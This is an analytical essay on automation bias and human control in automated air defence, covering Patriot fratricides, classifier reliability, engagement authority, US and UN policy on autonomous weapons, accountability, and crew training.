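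The operator's check helps a great deal, but only if operators still look carefully after seeing the score. If they look less carefully when they see "95%" and catch only 10% of the false alarms, they approve shots at 54 friendly aircraft, and 71% of the shots they approve are correct.

A change in the traffic is one of two changes that could have produced the drop. If half the tracks in testing were hostile, compared with 11% in the new theatre, the score would be right about 70% of the time there, even if the software separated missiles from aircraft as well as before. A crew who knew the new mix could correct the score with Bayes' rule.

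The other possibility is that the software has become worse at telling the objects apart, perhaps because allied pilots in this theatre fly an aircraft that was missing from the training data. Suppose half the tracks are still hostile. A 95% score used to be 19 times as likely for a hostile track as for a friendly one, and is now only 2.3 times as likely. Adjusting for the traffic will not fix this. The developers need examples of the missing aircraft, and until they have those, the crew should doubt the label whenever that aircraft may be nearby.

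A crew can detect the drop only by finding out what the tracks were. It might, for example, stop trusting the score if at least four of the next 20 confirmed tracks were wrong. At 70% accuracy it would notice the problem 89% of the time, and at 95% accuracy it would wrongly stop trusting the score less than 2% of the time. But Patriot crews made only eleven engagements during the invasion of Iraq. At 70% accuracy, a crew that learned by firing would also shoot down an average of six friendly aircraft in 20 engagements. It would be safer to run the software in the new theatre for a while without acting on its labels, and to compare them with flight records.

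### Conditions missing from the training data

A machine-learning model can perform poorly on data that differ from its training examples, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. In air defence, the weather, terrain, enemy weapons and allied aircraft can all change between theatres, and the Army may also replace the radar.

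Written rules have this weakness too, as the Tornado case showed. But a learned classifier may perform well on most unfamiliar aircraft and badly on one, and its developers may not know which one until they test the classifier on it.

The trials need a lot of data, because errors against friendly aircraft must be very rare. As a rule of thumb, if software handles 3,000 independent friendly tracks without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below one in 1,000. In the Iraqi example, the rate had to be about one in 41,000 for nine alarms in ten to be right. Showing that with the same confidence would take some 123,000 friendly tracks without a false alarm, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test. Developers can simulate most of these tracks, but a simulation can't include a quirk of the real radar that nobody knew about.

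Ukraine has more combat data than most countries. An electronic system analyses every attack, including missile trajectories and where defenders shot down Shaheds, according to NV's *Ukraine boosts air defense, launches digital system to analyze Russian attacks*. Ukraine has also agreed with the American software company Palantir to use four years of war data to train AI that predicts attacks and directs autonomous interceptors, RBC-Ukraine reports. As of early 2026, that system had only been announced. Such data could make software very good at recognising Shaheds, but 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions contain little that would help it tell a friendly jet from a cruise missile.

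An enemy has reason to deceive the sensors and to look for conditions in which the software performs badly. Ordinary test results are then too optimistic, because they average over conditions that were not chosen to cause mistakes.

Opaque reasoning makes all of this harder to handle on watch, because an operator who sees only that a learned label was wrong can't tell whether to doubt one sector, one type of aircraft or the whole system. Still, opacity changes less for the crew than for the engineers, since the crew that shot down the Tornado didn't know how broad the written rule was either. Readable rules help operators only if someone tells them what the rules get wrong, and developers can also tell them the known weak points of a classifier that can't be fully explained.

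### Updates and relearning trust

A software update may make a crew's knowledge of where the software fails out of date. Suppose the old version mislabels 50 of 1,000 tracks: 45 of the 900 routine tracks and 5 of the 100 low-flying ones. The new version mislabels only 30, but 10 of these are routine and 20 are low-flying. Overall accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%, while the error rate for low-flying tracks has risen from 5% to 20%. A crew that had learned to trust the labels on low-flying tracks now trusts them too much.

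Retraining a classifier can have side effects because the same internal numbers affect how it classifies many kinds of track. Editing a written rule can also have side effects, but engineers have a better idea of where to look for them.

Frequent updates are already part of air defence. According to Barone, IBCS has 5.7 million lines of code in 110 modules, which Northrop Grumman is reorganising so that it can add new sensors and weapons faster. Hidabroot reports that Moshe Patel, who heads Israel's missile defence organisation, said real-time adjustments during the war had dramatically improved the country's air defences, especially the medium-range David's Sling. Israel's Ministry of Defense announced one series of David's Sling upgrade tests in August 2025 (*David's Sling Air and Missile Defense System Successfully Completes Advanced Upgrade Tests*, 2025) and another in February 2026.

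Slow updates can also do harm. The patch that would have corrected Patriot's clock reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit. A crew is usually better off with a known fault corrected, but it needs to know what else the update changed. The most helpful preparation would be a list of the kinds of track on which the new version gives different answers from the old one, and a simulator session on those tracks. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the problem with the low-flying tracks.

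Testers have a similar problem because a test report on one version may not hold for the next. GAO, the congressional audit office that investigated Dhahran, has recommended that the Defense Department require repeated testing and continuing user input. The department agreed fully with seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

A bad update can also reach many batteries at once. *Algorithmic Fratricide* points out that every site running the same model would repeat the error, and it recommends deciding in advance who may switch the model off and how crews would then work by hand. For the same reason, if two batteries running the same model agree on a label, their agreement is not independent evidence.

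### The case for learned classifiers

Better discrimination could do more to prevent fratricide than a careful operator can. In the Iraqi example, the operator's check left about eight false engagements. If a learned classifier cut the software's false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, there would be about four false alarms before the operator checked them, and 68% of alarms would be right instead of 18%. The improvement is plausible because a classifier can use details of a radar echo that are hard to describe in a rule, such as the flicker from a drone's propellers. Fewer false alarms could also reduce disuse.

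A fixed yes-or-no rule gives the same label to a track that barely meets its criteria and one that meets them easily. A learned classifier might have scored the Tornado at 55%, and a crew that saw this score would have had a reason to wait. This is an advantage over the rules used in 2003, but engineers can also calculate probabilities without machine learning, using equations they write themselves. The score would also have helped only if it was calibrated for allied aircraft returning over Kuwait.

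The claim that machine learning increases speed has the most test evidence. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind DASH, said initial results showed machines making recommendations 16 times as fast, according to Collins. Those trials covered battle management in general, so they support the claim for choosing weapons and planning, but not for classifying tracks. Ukraine's drones have used AI elements in combat, which is stronger evidence that the technology can work than a demonstration is. But the manufacturer's count includes only interceptions, not failures, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

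Evidence for better discrimination is much weaker. Barone reports that IBCS has succeeded in all 32 live-fire engagements, some of them under electronic attack. Even if the engagements were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with that record. The figure measures whether the system hit its targets, not how often the software would mislabel a friendly aircraft.

Official tests may have measured this, but the most relevant reports are classified. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, published a classified assessment of the Army's new air defence radar in April 2025 and plans another before the Army sends the radar to Guam. In its public summary of a newer launcher system that works with IBCS, DOT&E wrote that the prototype showed "some capability" against its intended threats and needs more testing.

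To support the claim about discrimination, a developer would need to publish false alarm rates for the old rules and the learned classifier on the same tracks of friendly aircraft. To support the claim about uncertainty, the developer would need to show how often the scores were right in a theatre that supplied none of the training data. Neither result appears to be public for any of these systems.

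## Who decides to fire, and how much a veto is worth

Someone has to decide whether to fire on the basis of a label, however accurate it is. The value of an operator's right to veto the shot depends on how much time and evidence the operator has, and both vary with the kind of missile.

### The time left for judgment

The crew can spend on judgment whatever remains of the missile's flight after the radar has tracked it and the interceptor has had time to reach it:

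time for judgment = distance / speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

Suppose tracking and classification take 10 seconds and the interceptor flies for 25, a total of 35 seconds. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Patriot or Aegis.

| | Ballistic missile | Low-flying cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 km/s | 0.25 km/s |
| Distance when the radar first detects it | 100 km | 30 km |
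| Time until it arrives | 50 s | 120 s |
| Time left for judgment | 15 s | 85 s |
| The same, if tracking takes 10 s longer | 5 s | 75 s |
| The same, if the radar detects it 20% closer | 5 s | 61 s |

The crew has more than five times as long to judge the cruise missile as the ballistic missile, although the radar detects the cruise missile much closer. The 15 seconds for the ballistic missile would fall to zero if the radar first detected it at 70 km. All these figures overstate the time available, because they assume the interceptor can meet the missile at the moment it arrives.

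In 15 seconds an operator can compare the track's speed and height with its label and check whether the predicted impact point lies in a defended area. These checks are enough to reject a "ballistic missile" that is flying level at an airliner's speed, but not to expose a false track with plausible values, because the speed, height and impact point all come from the track itself. The operator may already know whether the warning network has reported a launch, but has no time to call and ask.

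In 85 seconds the crew could send another IFF query in a different mode, ask headquarters whether any friendly aircraft are due, and watch the track. The reply from headquarters would be independent evidence. Watching helps less, since a cruise missile can turn just as an aircraft can. To ask headquarters, the crew need a working radio and someone at the other end who knows the answer. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the RAF board's estimate, but no direct link to their battalion. If five cruise missiles arrive together, one operator who checks them in turn has 17 seconds for each.

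A crew that deliberates too long may still have time to fire, but not to fire again if the first interceptor misses. Suppose the crew needs 10 seconds to see whether it has missed before firing a second. Tracking, two flights and the assessment take 70 seconds, which leaves 50 seconds for judgment against the cruise missile. Against the ballistic missile there is never time for this sequence, so a crew that wants two chances has to fire two interceptors close together.

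All of this describes semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode the software may launch as soon as it has classified the track, and the operator can then only abort the interceptor during its 25-second flight. If the operator aborts more than 15 seconds into the flight and the ballistic missile turns out to be real, a new interceptor can't reach it in time.

### Decisions made before the track appears

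Engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot, may belong to the crew, their battalion or a more distant headquarters. If a request to that headquarters and its answer take 20 seconds, a headquarters that insists on approving each shot can still control fire at the cruise missile, but its answer about the ballistic missile will be too late. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown had this weakness.

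A headquarters can avoid this delay by deciding in advance what the crew may do. It can do so in several ways, and each has its own weakness.

| Decision made in advance | What it settles | How it can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | What justifies a shot, and who may order one | A friendly aircraft behaves as the rules expect an enemy to behave |
| Weapon control status | How sure the crew must be before firing | Friendly aircraft arrive while the status is permissive |
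| Protected zones and corridors | Where friendly aircraft should fly, and which places to defend | A pilot strays, or a planner routes the corridor past a battery that has not been told |
| Engagement mode | Whether the battery fires if the crew does nothing | Someone forgets which mode is on |

Weapon control status usually has three settings. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The setting therefore determines who bears the risk when a crew can't identify an aircraft. If an aircraft's transponder fails, "weapons free" puts its pilot in danger. "Weapons tight" protects the pilot, but it also protects an enemy aircraft that transmits nothing.

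Even a cautious setting such as "weapons hold" lets a crew fire in self-defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence, so "weapons hold" would still have allowed the shot. How well the setting prevents mistaken shots therefore depends on the accuracy of the label that triggers the exception.

Deciding early gives an officer more time but less information. Suppose a commander checks the flight schedule at 6 p.m. and finds that all friendly aircraft will have landed by midnight. The commander orders automatic fire at ballistic missiles and "weapons free" against everything else from midnight until dawn. The commander has hours to think, whereas an operator would have 15 seconds. But if two friendly jets return at 2 a.m., the order will still be in force, though the commander issued it believing that none would be flying. The crew of the USS Gettysburg made their decision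 under a similar false belief. An early decision is safer if it expires after a short time or is cancelled by a particular event, such as a change in the flight schedule.

### Whether setting the rules counts as human control

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep responsibility for a catapult launch from a carrier by leaving the controls alone. They keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than a pilot could. The Navy's flight manual tells them to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. On this view, people control the launch by deciding when it is safe to hand over to the computer.

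A large missile raid resembles a catapult launch in one way, because slow human intervention can make the result worse. But catapult launches are much the same every time, and nobody is trying to deceive the flight computer. Over Iraq in 2003, so many friendly aircraft were flying that it was not safe to let an automated system decide when to fire.

The main objection to control by advance rules is that the person who wrote the rule never saw the object it destroyed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. How serious this is depends on the rule. A commander who permits automatic fire at anything falling from the edge of space at 2 km/s doesn't know which missile the battery will hit, but has a good idea what kind of object it will be. A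 commander who permits automatic fire at "anti-radiation missiles", without knowing that a descending Tornado meets the definition, doesn't know even what kind of object the battery might hit.

Putting a person at the console doesn't answer the objection. According to Hawley, American rules required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot for roughly 20 years before 2017, but nobody clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials and developers thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station met the requirement. An operator who approves the system's label for a target in five seconds, with nothing to compare it with, may have less control over the outcome than the officer who chose the system's operating mode that afternoon.

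Setting rules in advance therefore gives people meaningful control if the person who sets them can foresee what the battery will fire at, and someone can withdraw them when that is no longer predictable. Automatic fire at ballistic missiles can meet these conditions when the software rarely reports missiles that do not exist. Patriot's use in 2003 did not meet them, because the people relying on the software's rules did not know what other than the intended targets would match those rules.

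This also suggests a better use for the operator, who cannot check every track in a raid but can keep checking the assumptions behind the rule, such as whether the corridor is still empty and whether a neighbouring radar is causing interference. Those checks take minutes instead of seconds, but they can begin before the first missile appears. An operator who finds a broken assumption can switch the battery to semi-automatic mode, which prevents a series of bad shots instead of one.

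The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) dealt with the same question in United Nations talks. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. On a literal reading, this includes any Patriot battery with an automatic mode, even while the crew is using the semi-automatic one, because the definition depends on what the system can do. The group left open the possibility of excluding some types of system later.

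Under the same draft, however, limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements are ways to ensure human judgement and control. These limits resemble the decisions an air defence headquarters makes in advance. The two provisions are compatible because a weapon can be autonomous when it fires and still be under human control through limits people have set.

### What American policy requires

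The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its guidelines are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Kahn notes that American policy deliberately calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, a phrase that covers many kinds of system and does not require a person to approve each shot. An officer may therefore be able to exercise that judgment by choosing automatic mode for a particular threat and period.

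An officer who orders a battery into automatic mode has the same duty of care as the person watching the screen. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

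The directive treats human-supervised defence against time-critical or saturation attacks separately. Patriot needs its automatic mode for these attacks, so supervision can't mean checking each track.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated text appears to be public, so the latest version outsiders can check is from January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A single switch can change a Patriot system from one to the other.

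Official statements have added to the confusion. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If "in the loop" means approving each shot, that has not been true of Patriot's automatic mode since 1991. The official may have meant only newer AI tools, or may count a person who can stop a shot as being in the loop. The doctrine concerns attacks on chosen targets, so it does not change the rules for missile defence, but air defence crews have used the arrangement it describes as a future possibility for decades.

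Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. The exemption makes sense, since a fixed delay could let missiles through in a raid, but it means the minimum would not apply to the crews with the least time. Even where it did apply, five seconds would be a weak safeguard if the operator had only the label to judge by.

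### The international texts on automation bias

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is a political commitment, not a treaty. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges governments to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, make judgments suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This includes the officers who approve a system's use, which matters when the important decision is which mode to use.

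In May 2025 the UN negotiators' draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December they had changed the verbs to "prevent and mitigate" but kept the qualifier "as much as possible". The newer wording suits ballistic missile defence better, because nobody can detect and correct an operator's bias within 15 seconds, but a headquarters can act on it months earlier. Neither version gives a way to measure whether a government has done enough.

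The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to a second UN transcript. In its working paper on the July draft, ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft's definition of these weapons workable and warned governments not to weaken it or narrow its scope.

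In November the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered treaty negotiations, which 163 states had supported at the General Assembly the month before.

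So far, the talks have produced no new binding rule on automation bias for air defence crews. Existing humanitarian law still applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. Those duties protect airliner passengers but do little for friendly fighter pilots, whose safety depends mainly on their own side's rules.

### Who answers for the shot

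After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Army board wanted the tactical director to receive a formal letter of reprimand from a general for not aborting the interceptors. Hawley thought that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had only followed their training, which their commanders had reinforced.

That training explains why the director believed the reports, but not why the director ordered the launchers made ready without remembering what that would do in automatic mode. Even so, a reprimand for failing to abort would have punished the last person who could have prevented the death, but not the commanders who had made a standby setting the only barrier to firing.

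Blaming "automation bias" can shift fault in the same way. The term directs attention to flaws in the operator's thinking and away from whoever wrote the criteria, shortened the course or sent the battery out without its radio. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms. In the weak form, operators follow the machine without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The paper associates the weak form with negligence, so attributing an error to automation bias can easily become a way of accusing the operator of negligence.

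But the same paper guards against carelessly attributing operators' mistakes to automation bias. To count as automation bias, a mistake must have been made with contrary evidence within the operator's reach and enough time to verify the output, and it must not have been caused by an unreasonable workload. Jovchevski and colleagues apply these conditions to reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving targets suggested by a system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the deaths resulted from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, but the conditions do not depend on whether the reports are accurate.

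By this standard, the F/A-18 shootdown was hardly a case of automation bias, at least on Hawley's account, because the false track's data matched a missile's and the crew had only seconds to find out more. The Tornado shootdown is a borderline case, because the display showed the aircraft's flight path but the Army had not taught the crew to recognise that the path contradicted the label. Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias carefully but still list both shootdowns among its harms.

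An experiment from 1992 that they describe fits the definition much better. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The pilots could have checked the instruments, so some criticism of them is fair. But when trained people make an error much more often with one design than with another, changing the design will prevent more accidents than punishing them. An inquiry into an air defence accident could run a similar test by showing the same tracks in a simulator to other crews with the same training. If most of them fire too, the fault probably lies with the training or the system.

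The case for holding a named person responsible is that law and discipline can't work without one. A court can't punish a classifier, and in the December 2025 UN draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". If nobody answers for a shot, each person involved can blame the software or someone else. Kahn compares accidents with autonomous weapons to ships running aground and aircraft crashing, for which armed forces already have rules assigning responsibility to commanders and operators. Operators who know they will have to explain a shot also have a reason to check it before approving it.

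This is a good argument for naming someone, but not specifically the person at the console. The officer who chose the mode, the one who accepted a known software fault and the one who sent the crew out without a link to headquarters could all be named too, and most of them had more than 15 seconds to think. The UN draft allows for this by requiring a responsible chain of command. But under the draft, governments "must" ensure individual accountability and only "should" provide understandable displays and training, or take measures against automation bias. A government could therefore follow every "must" in those provisions and still punish an operator for a mistake that its own neglect had made likely.

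Requiring someone to explain a decision is also different from punishing them for it. Requiring the director in 2003 to explain the order in full would have been reasonable, because an honest account would help the Army find the flaw in the standby arrangement. The threat of a reprimand makes an honest account less likely.

Punishing one crew also affects how the next one behaves. An officer who expects to lose their career for shooting down a friendly aircraft, but to face no penalty for letting a missile through, has a personal reason to hold fire even when headquarters would want the shot. Holding the commander who set the rule accountable for both the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles let through under it avoids this conflict.

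## Displays, training and crew organisation that keep trust in line with reliability

An operator with 15 seconds to judge a ballistic missile can use only what is on the screen and what they learned before the watch. Better displays, training and crew arrangements can help the operator use that time well, but some of them also take time. A check that is fast enough for a low-flying cruise missile may be too slow for a ballistic one.

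### Showing what a label is based on

A console that listed the software's reasons for the label "anti-radiation missile", such as a steep descent, a high speed and a missing IFF reply, would remind the operator not to count the missing reply again as separate evidence. Someone in the crew that shot down the Tornado might have made that mistake. On the USS Gettysburg, a notice that the IFF was faulty would have shown the watch how little "unknown" meant, though someone who knew of the fault would have had to enter it.

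Reading three short items might take four seconds. That is more than a quarter of the time available for the ballistic missile in the earlier example, but only a twentieth of the time for the cruise missile. Designers could shorten the reading time by showing only the item that fits the label worst.

A confidence score is quick to read. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which showing people how certain an AI system was changed how much they over-relied on it. They also describe adaptive explanations, which cover the alternatives when the system's confidence is low and only its top answer when confidence is high. For an ambiguous track, the console might list "friendly aircraft" as a close second and show what evidence would confirm the track's identity.

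All of this depends on the score being accurate in the theatre where the crew is working. The "95%" in the earlier example was right only 70% of the time after the software moved. Adding a local record, such as "14 of the last 20 checked tracks correct", would expose the problem but not measure it precisely, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 88%.

### Explanations that persuade

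In *Developing AI Trust*, a review written for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) call it a myth that explanations are enough to make operators trust an AI system appropriately. They cite research in which explanations added to operators' workload, confused them and made them trust a good system too little. In other studies, explanations increased over-reliance. One reason, according to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), is that people seldom examine each explanation and instead act on a general impression of whether the AI is trustworthy. The appearance of openness can raise trust even when the system has revealed nothing useful.

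The review covers AI systems in general, so it doesn't show how large these effects would be in a Patriot crew. To see why they matter, suppose persuasive explanations raised the operator's approval rate in the earlier examples from 95% to 98% for correct alarms and from 20% to 40% for false ones. Over Iraq, the operator would approve about 16 shots at friendly aircraft instead of eight, and would wrongly veto only 0.25 fewer shots at real missiles on average. In the raid of 100 missiles, the same explanations would cut wrongful vetoes from five to two and do almost no harm. A trial that tested explanations only in a raid would therefore overstate their value in conditions like those over Iraq.

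Razin and Alexander argue that operators need to know what a system is for and when they can expect it to work, more than how it works inside. For an air defence crew, the warning "this rule also matches aircraft making a steep descent" would be more useful than a picture of which radar returns most influenced a classifier, because the operator can check the warning against the track. The picture mainly gives the operator a reason to agree with the classifier.

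### Judging before seeing the label

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues recombined provide better experimental support for asking people for their judgment before showing them the machine's answer. A console could hide the machine's label until the operator has marked the track "missile", "aircraft" or "unsure".

If the operator took eight seconds to judge a track before seeing the software's label, seven seconds would remain for the ballistic missile and 77 for the cruise missile. Delaying the label only for tracks that might be aircraft would save time on the others, but it would rely on the software to identify possible aircraft correctly. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the software falsely reported a ballistic missile, so the label would not have been delayed and the operator would not have made an independent judgment first.

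A second operator who never sees the label could work in parallel without adding delay, if disagreements went to someone who could settle them quickly. This would take at least one more trained person per shift, or three per battery for round-the-clock cover in eight-hour shifts.

Adding only a confirmation button is easier but probably much less effective. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla added alerts and extra checks to two million cars in December 2023, after American regulators found that its driver assistance did not keep drivers engaged. Four months later, the regulators were investigating the update. Driving is a different task, but a console would have the same weakness, since an operator can dismiss a reminder to pay attention without looking at any evidence.

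### A second sensor that fails differently

A second radar may suffer from the same interference as the first, but a satellite that detects the heat of a missile launch would not, nor would a camera that can show whether the object has an aircraft's wings.

In the Iraqi example, the software raised about nine true alarms and 41 false ones. If a second sensor confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, 80% of the alarms it confirmed would be right, compared with 18% before. If the two sensors shared a weakness and the second confirmed half of the false alarms, only 28% would be right. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how differently the sensors fail, which the developer has to measure on tracks that the first sensor got wrong.

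Requiring confirmation before every shot would be a mistake, because in the large raid the second sensor would fail to confirm about ten real missiles. The crew should treat the second sensor's report as evidence, and fire without confirmation when a raid is under way and there is no time left to wait. The delay depends on the network. If matching the two sensors' tracks takes five seconds, the crew has ten seconds left for the ballistic missile.

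### Control over part of the automatic process

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, count human control as real only if a decision to fire or hold fire comes from conscious problem solving, not from merely going along with the system's recommendation. Hawley found that Patriot's automatic mode lacked points where operators could change one part of the process without switching all of it off. Adding such points is one way to help operators meet this standard.

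The Army's Weapon Safe feature let operators intervene just before launch. Other controls could let them intervene earlier. An operator who knows that a neighbouring radar is interfering in the north could require approval for shots in that sector and leave the rest on automatic. One who learns that the IFF has failed could stop the software from treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. These controls would let operators adjust the automation according to how far they trust it in each situation, mostly before a missile appeared.

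Too many controls would recreate the problem that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death. With four kinds of target and six sectors, a crew would have 24 settings to remember, and someone would eventually forget one. The screen should therefore show the combined effect of the settings in words, such as "will fire at ballistic missiles in all sectors except north if you do nothing". Software changes also create new training needs. According to Armed Forces Journal, the Army Research Laboratory's team expected better design to reduce the need for training, but found to its "mild surprise" that each design change altered how crews used the system, and so what they had to learn.

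### What the Army Research Laboratory tried after 2003

After investigating the 2003 shootdowns, the laboratory spent five more years working on Patriot. Its 2006 report set out how training should change. Hawley and Mares (2007) then turned that advice into a practical guide for battalion commanders, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, after watching a unit complete its training events without reaching its performance goals.

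The main proposal was deliberate practice, in which an expert watches the trainee work through a scenario written to exercise a particular skill, explains each mistake and has the trainee try again. Much of the unit training the team had observed was closer to free play. Crews ran through a scenario without close supervision and received little useful feedback, so they could repeat the same mistake many times.

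The team and the Army's air defence school demonstrated the alternative with members of a working Patriot unit, using stand-alone simulators, new lessons and expert operators as instructors. They wanted to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal reports positive results on every criterion but gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. Hawley was also on the team that designed the training. Although the demonstration is good evidence that a unit could train this way, it provides little evidence of how many errors the training would prevent.

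Afterwards, units were able to buy the extra simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It is easier to order equipment than to provide expert instructors with time to teach.

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a later Army project that tried to pass on experts' reasoning by computer. The researchers asked experienced operators which events force a decision and built exercises around those events. The exercises were set in an imaginary defence of the south-eastern United States and used no classified details of Patriot. Soldiers at Fort Bragg rated their own skills before and after using the trainer, and their ratings rose significantly in six of 11 areas.

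That result suggests that soldiers can get useful practice without a perfect copy of the console. But soldiers' ratings of their own skill after a course can't distinguish greater skill from greater confidence, and a more confident operator may overrule correct labels more often. A better measure would be whether soldiers accepted fewer wrong labels in a later exercise without rejecting more correct ones.

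### Why rote drills fail

Drills work well for packing up a battery, moving it and setting it up again, which the Army calls march order and emplacement. The steps come in a fixed order, and an instructor can time them and count mistakes. In an air battle, however, the crew's next step should depend on what the last track turned out to be, and several sequences of actions may work equally well.

Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. For example, a drill may test whether the operator approves a recommended shot within five seconds. An operator who passes every time has learned to approve quickly and, if the recommendation is always right, that checking the evidence wastes time. The crew and its commander then see good scores and believe the crew is ready.

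Automation makes the problem worse because operators learn so little from routine work. Identifying tracks by hand gradually teaches them which patterns belong together. They may never see those patterns if they receive finished labels, especially if the software filters out the raw data. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether operators should first learn on a less automated system, but leave the question open. A fairly cheap experiment could answer it by training two groups for the same number of hours, one of them starting on a less automated system, and then giving both the same misleading tracks.

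### How often the simulator should be wrong

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training crews on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". A simulator that only repeats the Tornado and F/A-18 incidents would soon stop surprising trainees. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they recognise it and play to win. They also cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen's warning that an abnormal event becomes routine once it is rehearsed. Instructors need many different examples of each kind of fault so that trainees learn to recognise interference in general, not just one well-known false track.

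Operators who train with realistic error rates learn what to expect on watch, but they learn slowly because errors are rare. In the Iraqi example, 60 fire units had 41 false alarms in a month, an average of less than one each, so a trainee could finish a four-month course having seen two or three. Raising the number of errors per hour gives trainees enough practice to learn what each fault looks like.

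An instructor can raise the number of software errors a trainee sees per hour in two ways. The first is to cut out the uneventful hours, packing the month's nine true alarms and 41 false ones into an afternoon. The share of alarms that are false stays the same, so the trainee learns a suitable degree of suspicion for that war. The second is to make the software wrong more often than it would be in service, which changes that share and may teach too much suspicion.

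Trainees who practised only the compressed month could still learn disuse. They would learn that four alarms in five are false, and in a missile raid, where nearly every alarm is real, they might look for mistakes and veto engagements of real threats. Training should therefore alternate the Iraqi mix with missile raids, and give trainees the outside information, such as a launch warning, that they need to recognise which situation they are in. Instructors should penalise a needless veto as severely as a needless shot.

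Telling trainees why the software fails also helps. Research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005), which Hawley and colleagues cite, suggests that people can manage imperfect automation if someone has warned them what kinds of errors it makes and why. An instructor can tell trainees that interference will be far more common in training than in service, without saying when it will happen. This may prevent disuse in air defence crews, but that is still a guess. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could always tell when to trust the system, and called for experiments.

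### How long expertise takes

Hawley and colleagues compared the time that different organisations took to qualify people for similar work. The figures date from about 2005.

| Job | Time to qualify | How the organisation used it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | 4 months of courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | 19 weeks of courses, more than half on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
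| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Several courses, with long periods in a unit between them |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

The report also cites an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert. Even if every working hour had been practice, an American Patriot officer would have reached about 1,700 hours in eight months.

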